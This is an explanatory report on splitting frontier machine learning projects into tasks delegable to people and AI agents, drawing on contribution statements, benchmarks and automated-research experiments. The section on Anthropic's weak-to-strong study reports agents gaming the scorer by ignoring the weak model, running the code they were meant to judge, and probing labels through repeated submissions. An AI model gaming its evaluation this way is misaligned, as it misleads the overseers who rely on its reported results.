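# Planning frontier machine learning projects and splitting them into tasks that can be delegated

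## What it means to split a machine learning project into parts for others to do

A frontier machine learning project is an effort to build an AI model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. It lasts months and involves too many people for everyone to keep track of all the work, so somebody has to divide the overall goal into tasks that others can take on. Until recently those others were colleagues, but now they also include AI agents, which are language models that write and run code, read files and start jobs on a computing cluster with little supervision. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), research staff at leading AI companies delegate core tasks to teams of AI systems, and some delegate all their coding.

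### How a frontier model project runs

Most of the planning leads up to one training run, called pretraining, that the team cannot repeat. In this run, a neural network works through trillions of words and word fragments and adjusts its internal parameters to predict what comes next. The run occupies thousands of specialised processors for weeks or months. If the team has chosen poor data or a bad setting, it may find out late, with no computing time left to start again.

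Researchers therefore try their ideas on small models first. To test a change, such as a different mix of text or a new kind of network layer, they train one small model with it and one without it, then compare the two. Changes that look good go on to a larger test. At some point the project's leads decide to scale up. They fix the design, the data and the size of the big run, and commit the computing budget. Their evidence is indirect, because an improvement in a small model can shrink or vanish in a large one. Once the big run has started, engineers watch it for hardware faults and signs that training is becoming unstable. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes this job as involving rules of thumb and interventions on the fly.

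Post-training follows, with shorter rounds of training on example answers, on judgments of the model's own answers, and on tasks with checkable results. It turns a predictor of text into a usable assistant or agent. Evaluation, which tests a model's abilities and safety, happens before any release and throughout the project, since every small experiment needs a measurement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the same process for a single improvement. Researchers design it, write evaluations, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs, and merge successful ideas into a core training run. A failure at any of these steps can delay the whole process.

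### Planner, executor and brief

A delegable unit is a piece of a project that someone else can finish and hand back for checking without knowing the whole project. "Find out why the training job crashes after a restart, and fix it" is usually such a unit, but "Make the next model better at mathematics" is not, because whoever takes it on has to know what else competes for the same data and computing time.

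The planner is the person or model that frames the question, divides the work and decides what follows from the results. An executor is the person or model that carries out one delegable unit, and the brief is the written instructions and context the executor receives. The same person can hold both roles. A researcher may plan in the morning and execute somebody else's unit in the afternoon, and an executor with a large unit has to plan inside it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found a clear division of labor among users of its coding agent, in which people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. Deciding how to build something includes some splitting, so the agent is an executor for its user but also does some planning within its own unit.

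The planner's work consists of three acts:

- Framing the problem means settling what the project has to find out, what would count as an answer and how much the answer is worth.
- Choosing the subtasks means deciding which pieces of work, in which order, would produce that answer, and which tempting pieces to leave out. Every unit on a list can be sensible while the list as a whole fails to settle the question.
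- Interpreting the results means deciding what the returned work implies for the project. An executor can report correctly that a score rose by half a point. Whether half a point justifies going ahead, running the test again or giving up is for the planner to say.

In practice the three overlap. A team may learn from an odd result that it asked the wrong question, and the planner then has to return to the framing.

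### What a benchmark task leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare models on equal terms. In CORE-Bench, a typical benchmark for research work, the model receives a published paper's code and data and must rerun the analysis to check that it gives the same results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from succeeding roughly 20% of the time in 2024 to saturating the benchmark fifteen months later. The task is real work and a useful part of research. But someone else has already chosen the paper, gathered the materials, set the task's limits and defined success, so in the terms above, the model receives a delegable unit with its brief.

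The same holds for the time horizon, the best-known summary of progress on long tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long a skilled person would take rather than how long the model runs. Anthropic reports that METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR's tasks can measure. The horizon depends a good deal on the success rate. At 80%, the longest that Chan and colleagues could cite in March 2026 was 1 hour and 10 minutes. A long horizon means that a planner can hand over larger units of work, but it is weaker evidence that the model could have thought of those units itself.

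Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, make this objection in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). They contrast fine-tuning a small GPT-2 model with coordinating five projects at once, across a million lines of code and without a clear criterion of success. Chan and colleagues likewise find that current benchmarks focus mainly on software engineering and less on generating and ranking research ideas.

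Some benchmark tasks leave the agent to decide what question to work on. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a suite of benchmarks for the stages of research, 13% of the tasks are open-ended and require the agent to define the problem itself, and another 27% require it to identify promising directions with minimal guidance. Such tasks are harder to mark because the marker has to judge whether the agent chose a problem worth solving.

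### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

We need a list of the tasks in a job to say how much of it a benchmark covers. Economists who study automation use O\*NET, a database of the tasks and skills in about 1,000 US jobs. The first task in its closest entry to AI researcher is analyzing problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything an AI researcher does. Epoch AI published a more detailed list in June 2026. Its researchers used a literature review and brainstorming to compile over sixty tasks at frontier AI companies, which they grouped into six phases: Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate.

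Each phase has its own inputs and outputs. The Run phase, for example, may take a benchmark and all its supporting software as input and produce a set of final results. It covers monitoring runs, keeping large hardware clusters healthy, and keeping the service that answers users' requests stable, and each of these areas contains individual tasks. The researchers decided against organizing everything by stage of training, partly because a task such as writing code for experiments would appear in every stage.

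The taxonomy splits a task when its parts would plausibly become automated at very different times. A planner needs pieces that someone can finish and hand back, so the taxonomy can't serve as a project plan. It also deliberately makes finer distinctions among tasks that need research taste, the ability to judge, before the results are in, which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. One example is deciding whether to scale up a particular post-training recipe.

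Epoch's researchers then rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 1, it is occasionally convenient, and at 2, it speeds up parts of the task while a human drives and reviews everything. At 3, it does large chunks under close direction, while the human makes the decisions and puts the pieces together. At 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, with a human supervising and approving, and at 5, it works from end to end with little or no human involvement. The researchers call the ratings quite subjective, and according to a notice in the newsletter that published them, its posts give their authors' views, not necessarily those of Epoch AI.

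The planner is responsible for all of Decide and most of Design, which covers research ideas and the specifications that executors work from. The planner is also responsible for any part of Analyze that ends in a conclusion. Executors make plots and look for patterns across runs, and Chan and colleagues note that AI systems already help with both. Epoch's post gives no overall score for any of these three phases, but a companion document lists ratings for individual tasks.

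An older Epoch study, *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), does compare phases. Owen interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their work and which parts of it AI might take over. His categories differ somewhat from the later six, so the match in the table is approximate.

| Phase | What it covers | Mostly whose work | How the 2024 interviews came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Planner | Harder to automate |
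| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Planner | Ideas harder; detailed experiment plans unclear |
| Build | Code and datasets | Executor | Prototypes and debugging easier; performance engineering unclear |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving | Executor | Monitoring easier; organizing distributed training unclear |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Planner | Harder to automate |
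| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Both | No rating |

Owen found that high-level planning took these researchers relatively little time but was crucial to a project's productivity. The findings on detailed planning were unclear because the participants disagreed on how formulaic it is. Some detailed planning is already delegated, as when a student carries out an advisor's project idea.

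Eight interviews from 2024 are weak evidence for 2026. The participants' forecasts about coding now look wrong, and they may have been just as wrong about planning. Only two of the eight expected agents to implement experiments from plain-language descriptions within five years. Two years later, OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

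More recent figures still show AI further along in execution than in planning. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the technical report on an open model for mathematics and search, includes a survey in which nine core contributors rated AI's autonomy in 11 kinds of research and development work. They used their own five-level scale, which does not convert to Epoch's. Experimentation and monitoring reached level 4, while the design of model architectures and learning algorithms was at level 2, where AI executes workflows that humans have specified. Only one of the 99 ratings was a 5, the level at which AI also identifies the research objectives. These ratings come from one team judging its own project, though the raters had just done the work. OpenAI sorted its coding agents' output by Epoch's phases and found that high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the text.

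Anthropic has reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work and that no measured part of that work runs fully autonomously. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) points out that the company published these levels only as shares of the total, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 26% is in Decide or Analyze and how much is in Build.

There is some evidence on the other side. According to work that Chan and colleagues cite, AI systems can predict which of two research ideas will do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. This is an important part of the planner's job, but it only involves choosing between ideas that somebody has already written down.

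### An invented example: the web-text filter

The following case and its figures are invented. A company is preparing its next large pretraining run, mostly on text from web pages. Raw web text contains spam, menus, duplicated passages and a lot of nonsense, so the company filters out pages using hand-written rules. A colleague has now built a new filter, a small model that scores every page for quality and drops the low-scoring ones. The team must decide which filter to use for the large run.

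The large run will use 20 million GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one of the processors that train the model. The team has 40,000 GPU-hours for experiments on the filter, or 0.2% of the large run's total. The planner is a research lead. She has two engineers, one who maintains the software that prepares the text and one who runs evaluations, and she can run up to ten coding agents at a time. The decision is due in four weeks, when the company freezes the dataset, and the large run starts a week later.

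The lead could hand parts of this decision to the engineers and the agents, or give all of it to one agent and wait for its recommendation. High benchmark scores might tempt her to choose the second option, even though *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes existing evidence, including benchmarks, as insufficient for measuring how far the automation of AI research has come. Her choice therefore depends on whether benchmarks test the skill of framing, dividing and interpreting a project at all, and on which people and models have that skill.

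## How large model teams have divided their work

Companies rarely publish their plans for large model projects, but many of their technical papers include a contribution statement, which lists who worked on which part. These statements are some of the best public evidence of how teams have split such projects. They show how work was divided among groups of people, and each group's share is much larger than a single task that a planner would write a brief for and delegate.

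### What the statements list

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives one of the most detailed accounts of how a team divided its work. OpenAI grouped its staff into six workstreams: pretraining, long context (the handling of long inputs), vision, reinforcement learning and alignment, evaluation and analysis, and deployment. Each workstream has its own leads, and below them shorter lists of names for particular jobs. The six lists under pretraining cover data, the computing cluster, the software that spreads training across it, hardware correctness, optimization and network design, and "training run babysitting", which means watching the run and dealing with faults. Some of the lead roles are narrow, such as "uptime and stability", which one person led.

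Google credited its leads in a similar way in *Gemini* (2023), where 34 people led 16 areas, including text, vision, audio, safety and tool use. *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, groups contributors under headings for training methods, post-training, data and computing infrastructure, plus one for "technical leadership and cross-workstream contributions". The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese collaboration, has 11 headings, including separate ones for methods and data in each of pretraining, mid-training (a shorter stage between the other two) and post-training. *K2-Horizon* (2026) lists data contributors separately for the same three stages, while *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses four broad groups.

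Other companies give much less detail. *Llama 2* (2023) sorts Meta's contributors by rank. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) sorts them by time spent on Llama 3, which was at least two-thirds of the project for core contributors and at least a fifth for other contributors. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists contributors in only three groups, and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Bai, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives one alphabetical list of core contributors.

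| Paper | Year | Contributors | Workstreams named | Roles that cross workstreams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GPT-4 Technical Report* | 2023 | About 280 staff | Pretraining, long context, vision, reinforcement learning and alignment, evaluation, deployment | Program managers, compute allocation, run babysitting |
| *Llama 2* | 2023 | 68 | None | Two leadership groups |
| *Gemini* | 2023 | 34 area leads | 16 areas, including data, evaluation and infrastructure | Program lead, overall technical lead, operations |
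| Grattafiori and colleagues (Llama 3) | 2024 | 557 | None | None |
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | 2024 | 197 | Research and engineering, data annotation, business and compliance | None |
| *Olmo 3* | 2025 | 5 cross-workstream leads | Training methods, post-training, data, computing infrastructure | Technical leadership |
| Bai and colleagues (Qwen3-VL) | 2025 | 64 core | None | None |
| *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* | 2026 | 17 | Infrastructure, architecture, methods and data for three stages, evaluation | Advising and project management |
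| *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* | 2026 | 36 | Evaluation, data and model development, architecture, inference infrastructure | None |
| *K2-Horizon* | 2026 | 35 core, on data only | Data for three training stages | A lead shared between stages |

These figures count each distinct name once. The GPT-4 figure excludes testers from outside the company. Llama 3's list has 559 entries, but two names appear twice. DeepSeek-V3's list has 199 entries, including two people who are each listed in two groups. For Gemini, Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon, each count covers only the people described in its table cell.

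The totals are a poor guide to team size because each company decided whom to include. Llama 3 seems to have had eight times as many contributors as Llama 2, but Meta also changed how it sorted them, and outsiders can't tell how much of the increase that explains.

### Which divisions recur

Every statement here that names workstreams includes data work, and nearly all include evaluation and infrastructure. Data teams can be very large. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) lists 68 people under pretraining data, as many as *Llama 2* lists for the whole project. Evaluation can also take up a large share of a team. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a model for research tasks from the Chinese company StepFun. Excluding the project's sponsors, 19 of the 61 people listed worked on evaluation.

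Teams are less consistent in how they divide data work from training. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* separates the two at every stage, but StepFun has a single group for research and data, and *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* groups data curation with model development. A planner can't conclude from these papers that choosing data and running training experiments are separate jobs.

Many people appear under several headings. In GPT-4's pretraining workstream, all 24 people who watched the training run also had another job on the project. This makes sense if a fault can come from the data, the hardware or the training software, since someone who knows only one of these may not recognise the cause. The vision workstream has its own lists for the cluster and the training software, but four of the five people on its cluster list are also on pretraining's cluster list, and six of the twelve on its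 training software list are also on pretraining's. Four people held lead roles in both workstreams.

People in smaller projects also work across several areas. One person appears under 10 of LLM-jp-4's 11 headings and is the only one listed for post-training methods. In *K2-Horizon*, 7 of the 11 people who worked on pretraining data also worked on data for both later stages.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* is the exception, since it lists each of its 36 people exactly once. They may have stayed within their groups, or the company may have listed everyone only under their main job. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* gives people's main roles but warns that many contributions spanned several aspects of the project.

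Large model teams have both technical and organizational leaders. *Gemini* lists a program lead and an overall technical lead, and its largest group of area leads, five people, ran operations. For GPT-4, OpenAI listed program managers for the early stage and the release, as well as two people who supported the allocation of computing power. *Apriel-1.5-15b-Thinker* (Radhakrishna, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) divides technical leadership by stage, with one co-lead for pretraining and architecture and another for mid-training and post-training. In *Olmo 3*, at least four of the five leads who worked across workstreams also appear under a technical heading, so they did detailed work as well as coordinating the project.

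Planning is harder to find in contribution statements. Even GPT-4's long contribution statement has no heading for choosing which experiments to run or deciding what their results meant for the large run. The closest heading is "Capability prediction", listed under evaluation with two co-leads. Overall leads presumably made many of these decisions, but their titles don't show how.

### What the statements leave out

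A team writes its contribution statement after the project ends, when it knows which work made it into the model, so abandoned work usually has no heading. GPT-4's statement includes credits for an "initial prototype lead" for vision and for "initial fine-tuning derisking", but it doesn't list what the team tried and dropped.

The technical part of a paper can show some of how the work was divided. DeepSeek's engineers wanted to train with 8-bit numbers, which take less computing power to process than the usual 16-bit ones but are less precise. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says they compared the two formats on a model of about 16 billion parameters and another of about 230 billion, and the training error differed by less than 0.25%. When they tried a simpler way of rounding some of the numbers, training of the smaller model broke down. Both experiments look like tasks that could be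 delegated, and the failed one was useful because it ruled out an option. The report's contribution statement lists 150 people under research and engineering but doesn't connect either experiment to a person.

The statements also don't show how long a unit of work took. Llama 3's thresholds measure how much of the project each person was there for, so they would include someone who spent months on a dead end but could exclude someone who solved a crucial problem in a few weeks. Training logbooks, which some teams keep during a run, are better evidence of when things happened.

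The statements also give credit, which matters for careers, and team members decide how to give it. David Farhi managed GPT-4's optimization team and was also responsible for authorship and credit attribution on GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT‑4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023), the credits for the model's vision features, names Raul Puri, one of the leads on those features, as the person who assembled the list. This doesn't make either list wrong, but a heading may exist because a group deserved recognition, even if its work was hard to separate from everyone else's.

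Some headings clearly come from the organization chart. *Orca* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) lists brand management and platform management beside pretraining and evaluation. Radhakrishna and colleagues include the titles of two vice presidents. They also credit 17 people whose work on earlier models they reused, and 19 core and secondary contributors to the new one. Most of the other statements cover only the current project, so they leave out any work that an earlier team had already done.

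### Conway's law and the mirroring hypothesis

Another problem with the organization chart is that it can affect the design itself. The computer scientist Melvin Conway argued in *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968) that organizations produce designs that copy their own communication structures, an idea that became known as Conway's law.

Before anyone can design a large system, somebody has to make a provisional guess at its parts and assign a group to each. People then talk mostly within their own groups. Two parts will only work together if their designers have agreed on how to connect them, so connections tend to appear where people were already talking. Other useful connections may never be made because the people who could have made them never spoke to each other.

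Conway thought large projects were especially vulnerable. Managers under pressure add people, and the number of pairs who might need to talk grows as roughly half the square of the number of people. GPT-4's roughly 280 staff form about 39,000 pairs. No organization can keep that many channels open, so managers restrict communication, often to the reporting lines. Conway recommended organizing a design effort around the need for communication. But that need depends on the current design, and the first design is almost never the best, so both the design and the organization have to be able to change.

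Management researchers have a more general version called the mirroring hypothesis. *The mirroring hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) defines it by comparing two networks. The first links tasks when a change in one may require a change in the other. The second links people who have organizational ties, such as regular communication, a shared location or a common employer. In the paper's example, Bob's task depends on Alice's, while Carol's is independent of both. The hypothesis predicts a tie between Alice and Bob and none between Carol and either of them.

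Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies to see whether this happens. Among the studies of industries and firms that looked for a match between the two networks, 70% found strong evidence of one, 22% gave partial support and 8% gave none. But 56% of the comparable studies of open collaborative projects, which were mostly in software, did not support the hypothesis. Colfer and Baldwin think digital tools let these groups coordinate without the usual ties. Their review only goes up to 2015, so it provides no direct evidence about large language model projects.

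When a team's structure matches the dependencies between its tasks, either could have come first. Managers may have put people together because their tasks depended on each other, or the tasks may have become connected because the same people were doing them. GPT-4's separate vision workstream could mean that vision was easy to separate from the rest of the model, or that OpenAI already had a vision team. Similarly, the people who worked on all three stages of K2-Horizon's data may have done so because decisions about one stage affected the others, or because they belonged to a data team that moved from stage to stage.

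Very different organizations separate out data, evaluation and infrastructure, which is some evidence that the work naturally divides this way. The evidence isn't strong, because AI companies hire from one another and read one another's papers. A record of how often a change in one workstream forced a change in another would be better evidence, but contribution statements don't include that.

The research lead in the web-text filter example could easily make the same mistake by giving half the question to her text-preparation engineer and half to her evaluation engineer. The best way to test the filter may depend on which pages it removes. If the engineers only meet at the end, they may find that the evaluation missed the kind of text the filter had damaged. Colfer and Baldwin warn that people who divide a system too early can miss hidden dependencies of this kind. They also cite research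 which found that firms that assemble complex products need to know about much more than the parts they make themselves. Similarly, the lead can delegate both halves, but she has to understand enough of each to see how they affect one another.

### Whether newer papers disclose more

Among the large companies' papers, those for GPT-4 and Gemini, both from 2023, have the most detailed contribution statements. OpenAI still used specific headings in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), including inference compute and pricing. For its o1 reasoning model, however, OpenAI listed its reasoning researchers as foundational contributors, leadership and core contributors, which shows less about how they divided the research.

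Other companies have changed little. Meta named no workstreams for Llama 2 or Llama 3. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei et al., 2025) kept DeepSeek's three groups, and *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin et al., 2026) still used broad ones such as "Research & Engineering". Most of the informative contribution statements from 2025 and 2026 come from teams that release their models openly, such as the Olmo 3, LLM-jp-4 and K2-Horizon teams. Their headings are useful but rarely describe individual roles as precisely as GPT-4's did. This selection of papers is too small to establish a trend for the whole field.

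A company can also name its contributors in detail while withholding much about the project. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI*, an assessment of what the company disclosed about GPT-4, quotes its decision to withhold the model's size, hardware, training compute and how it built the dataset, so we don't know what the people credited with GPT-4's data did with it. By contrast, the DeepSeek-V3 report describes experiments in detail but gives very little information about who did what.

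The statements for LLM-jp-4 and AliceAI list only people, so they don't show how much work those people delegated to AI agents. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* acknowledges help from a model, but only with the paper's wording, formatting and style.

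## Turning a research goal into a question that can be split

Research goals often start out vague, such as "improve the data". Before planners can divide such a goal, they have to turn it into a question whose answer would change what the team does next.

Suppose the research lead in the web-text filter example skips this step and tells four agents to "see if the filter helps". The first agent compares the new filter with no filter at all and finds a large improvement, although the company's hand-written rules already remove most of the spam. The second compares the new filter with those rules on a reading test and finds that the filter does better. The third uses a mathematics test and finds that it does worse, because it removed forum pages with worked solutions. The fourth reads a few hundred of the removed pages and reports that most of them were bad. All four did competent work, but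 each answered a different question, so the lead can't combine their reports into a decision.

### Five things to settle before dividing the work

A planner can avoid most of this trouble by writing down five things first. The lead's answers below use invented figures, like the rest of the example.

1. The decision that the work must inform. The team will choose between the hand-written rules and the new filter when it freezes the dataset in four weeks. If the evidence is still unclear by then, it will keep the rules.
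2. The measurement that will settle it. The lead will train models in pairs that differ only in the filter. She will compare their average accuracy on tests that the evaluation engineer fixes before the first run. Repeated runs of the same small model usually differ by about half a point, so she asks for a lead of at least one point.
3. The baseline, which is the best alternative already available. Here it is the current rules, and not unfiltered text. Both filters get the same training settings and the same number of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads.
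4. The budget. Three pairs of models with 1 billion parameters come first, at 500 GPU-hours per model, or 3,000 in total. Two pairs with 7 billion parameters may follow, at 3,500 GPU-hours per model, or 14,000 in total. That leaves 23,000 of the 40,000 GPU-hours for preparing text, running tests, repeating failed runs and one follow-up.
5. The result that would end the project. If the new filter leads by less than one point on average after the three small pairs, the team keeps the rules and stops. Without a limit like this, somebody can always propose one more version of the filter.

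An executor can now build the two datasets or run the tests without having to decide what "helps" means.

*LoopTitan* (2026), a paper on neural network design by researchers working with AI agents, describes a similar procedure in a real project. The researchers posed the questions and wrote or approved a specification for each of 12 studies. Each specification named the models to compare, the only differences between them, and the settings that every run shared, with a reason for each setting. It also gave a rule for any setting that could vary. Agents wrote the code and ran the experiments, but any change to what a study compared had to go back to the researchers. In 11 of the 12 studies, the team registered its predictions before it had results, which makes it harder to reinterpret a disappointing result. The team also released 482 run records, including 31 failed or killed runs, so readers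 can see some of the abandoned work that contribution statements leave out.

### How proxy metrics fail

The lead cares about the large run, but she can't train the large model twice to compare filters. She has to rely on proxy metrics, which are measurements that are easier to get than the result they stand in for. Here, the small models' scores stand in for the large model's, and the tests stand in for the model's usefulness.

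A proxy can fail because a small experiment leaves out something that happens only at full scale. Suppose the large run will train on 12 trillion tokens. The hand-written rules leave 12 trillion tokens of text, so the model would train on each page once. The new filter leaves only 1.2 trillion, so the model would train on each page ten times. A small model that trains on 120 billion tokens doesn't need to repeat pages with either filter, so its score rises with the cleaner text. The large model would learn less from each repeat, and might gain nothing from the new filter.

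The lead can correct for this by shrinking the supply of text along with the run. The small run is 1% as long as the large one, so she gives it a random 1% of the pages that each filter keeps. With the new filter, that is 12 billion tokens, which the small model goes through ten times, as the large one does. A larger model may still respond differently to repetition, which is one reason to test two sizes. If the new filter leads by three points at 1 billion parameters but only one point at 7 billion, its advantage may disappear at the size of the large run.

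Proxies also become less reliable when someone is optimising them. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), coding agents repeatedly revised an algorithm for Quran recitation data to lower its error score. The experimenters told the agents that there was a second, held-out dataset and that memorising the first would not help with it. One run by Claude and one by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reached almost the same error on the first dataset, 0.044 and 0.045. On the held-out data, their errors were 0.080 and 0.588. Most of the Codex run's held-out error came from abstention errors, a separate part of the score, so the run had a specific fault that didn't show up in its score on the first dataset. The comparison had only five runs, so it is weak evidence about which agent is better, but it shows that an agent can have a low error on the data it is optimising and a high error on held-out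 data.

### Anthropic's study of automated researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), which describes an experiment in which people framed a question and AI agents did most of the remaining research. The agents' task was to find better ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. People may face this problem if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

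In the experiment, a weak model with half a billion parameters labels a set of examples and gets some of them wrong. A stronger model with 4 billion parameters then has to learn the task without seeing the correct labels. The researchers measured success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (strong model's score with the new method − weak model's score) ÷ (strong model's score with correct labels − weak model's score)

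If the weak model scored 60% and the strong model would score 80% with correct labels, a method that brought the strong model to 65% would have a PGR of 0.25.

The main task was to judge which of two chat answers was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours in total and about $18,000 of computing and model use. Each agent worked in its own isolated environment, shared findings and code with the others, and sent predictions to a server that returned a score.

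The comparison favours the agents. They could invent new methods, while the researchers were tuning old ones. The agents also had far more working time, since even at 12 hours a day, two people would have worked only 168 hours. And the agents could submit unlimited predictions, so they chose their methods using the same data that produced their final score.

Results on new data are therefore more informative. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the best method reached 0.94 on a mathematics task and 0.47 on a coding task, still double the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse.

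The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' "most effective" method, but Wen and colleagues describe it only as one of the top performers and give its PGR on the small models as 0.78, so the trial didn't test the method that reached 0.97. The researchers suspect that their way of extracting the model's preferences between answers was too simple. One attempt with one method can't show that the agents' ideas fail at scale, but in this case a large gain on small models didn't carry over.

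The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the weak model. On the coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Some agents worked out correct labels by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score went up. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, even though they had worked hard to make the tasks resistant to cheating. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. Limiting submissions suppressed the tricks only when the limit was very strict, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

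### How much of the success the framing can claim

People chose the problem, the models, the datasets and the score. They also supplied working code for the existing methods and gave each agent a rough direction, such as reweighting the training data. The agents came up with specific methods, designed and ran the experiments, and decided what to try next.

The researchers measured the effect of only one part of this framing, the assigned directions. Nine agents with assigned directions reached 0.97, while nine without them soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under 0.69, almost three times the human baseline. The directions therefore account for roughly four-tenths of the 0.74 that the first team gained over the human baseline. The researchers ran only one team in each condition, so a repeat could give quite a different figure.

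We can't tell from the study how much the rest of the framing affected the results, because both teams had the same problem, data and score. To measure that, the researchers would have had to give some agents only the broad goal and let them choose their own measurement. The study is good evidence that agents can search for a method once people have made progress measurable, but almost no evidence that they could have framed the question. Anthropic itself describes the problem as "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has a single objective score.

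More detailed direction didn't always help. In development runs, the agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of proposing, planning, coding and testing, and much worse when they started from a long list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. Agents without a fixed workflow tended to test an idea with a small experiment before committing to full training. Wen and colleagues didn't confirm these findings at full scale, but the findings suggest that a planner should define the question and the measurement strictly and leave the executor some freedom over the method.

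Anthropic also suggests that many attempts might make up for a lack of research taste. That is plausible for this problem, where each training run took less than two hours and a server scored the result. The lead in the filter example can train only four of her larger models, so she has to choose her experiments more carefully.

### What happened when agents chose the questions

Agents had more control over framing in a trial on alphaXiv, a platform for discussing research papers, from 19 August to 12 November 2026. Nearly 1,000 agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026). People set the general directions and budgets. The agents formulated hypotheses, designed experiments and criticised one another's work, but often chose familiar topics and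 small variations on existing tests.

Two AI judges compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar papers by people, without knowing which were which. Their average scores out of 10 were:

| Criterion | Agents' papers | People's papers |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

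The agents led by about two points on how they carried out their studies and trailed by less than half a point on novelty and significance. However, AI judges may favour writing that resembles their own, and a tidy paper can still be wrong. *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026), from the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới, reports that checkers reran the code and compared the data in 156 cases where reviewers had raised important criticisms, and overturned the main conclusion in 77. The error rate across all 936 papers could be much lower because these cases were disputed, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about the high scores for rigour.

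The organisers' report, published on 19 November, has not been peer reviewed. It covers only computational research, and the laboratories reported how much people had intervened in their own work. But its finding about familiar topics fits other evidence. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of work on groups of research agents, cites a study in which agents explored a narrower range of questions than people do. The agents in Anthropic's experiment also converged on a few ideas when nobody gave them different starting points.

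iXBT adds that people had to go through the finished papers afterwards to work out which results deserved attention. A planner who names a decision at the start does some of that sorting in advance, because a result that couldn't affect the decision doesn't need a study.

### What researchers find hard about framing

The researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 already thought high-level planning would be harder to automate than most coding. Wen and colleagues are more specific about the difficulty. They conclude from Anthropic's experiment that the bottleneck in this kind of research is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve on without overfitting.

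People are also poor at predicting which directions will work. The agents succeeded in many directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail, so a planner who rules out unpromising directions at the start may lose some of the best ones. A planner can also wrongly rule out a direction because it failed in a small experiment. Methods that used reinforcement learning mostly failed on the study's small models, but the researchers think they might work on more capable ones.

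Production work adds requirements that are hard to put into one score. Wen and colleagues mention efficient use of hardware and compatibility with existing systems. In the filter example, the filter has to score every page before the dataset freeze, and the text-preparation engineer has to be able to maintain it. The lead should write these down as conditions, since a filter that gains two points but takes six weeks to run is no use to her.

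Her stopping rule would also make the team miss a filter that only helps larger models, because such a filter would fail the first test. She can accept that risk because the existing rules work and she has only four weeks. With a longer deadline, it might be worth training one pair of larger models even after a disappointing first result.

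## Deciding where to divide the project

Once a project has a clear question, the planner has to decide which parts of the work can go to different people. The main obstacle is coupling, which means that the best choice in one part depends on the choice made in another. If the best web-text filter depends on the training settings, even a careful engineer may choose the wrong filter without knowing those settings. Most of the theory on dividing such work comes from economics, software and product design.

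### Simon's watchmakers

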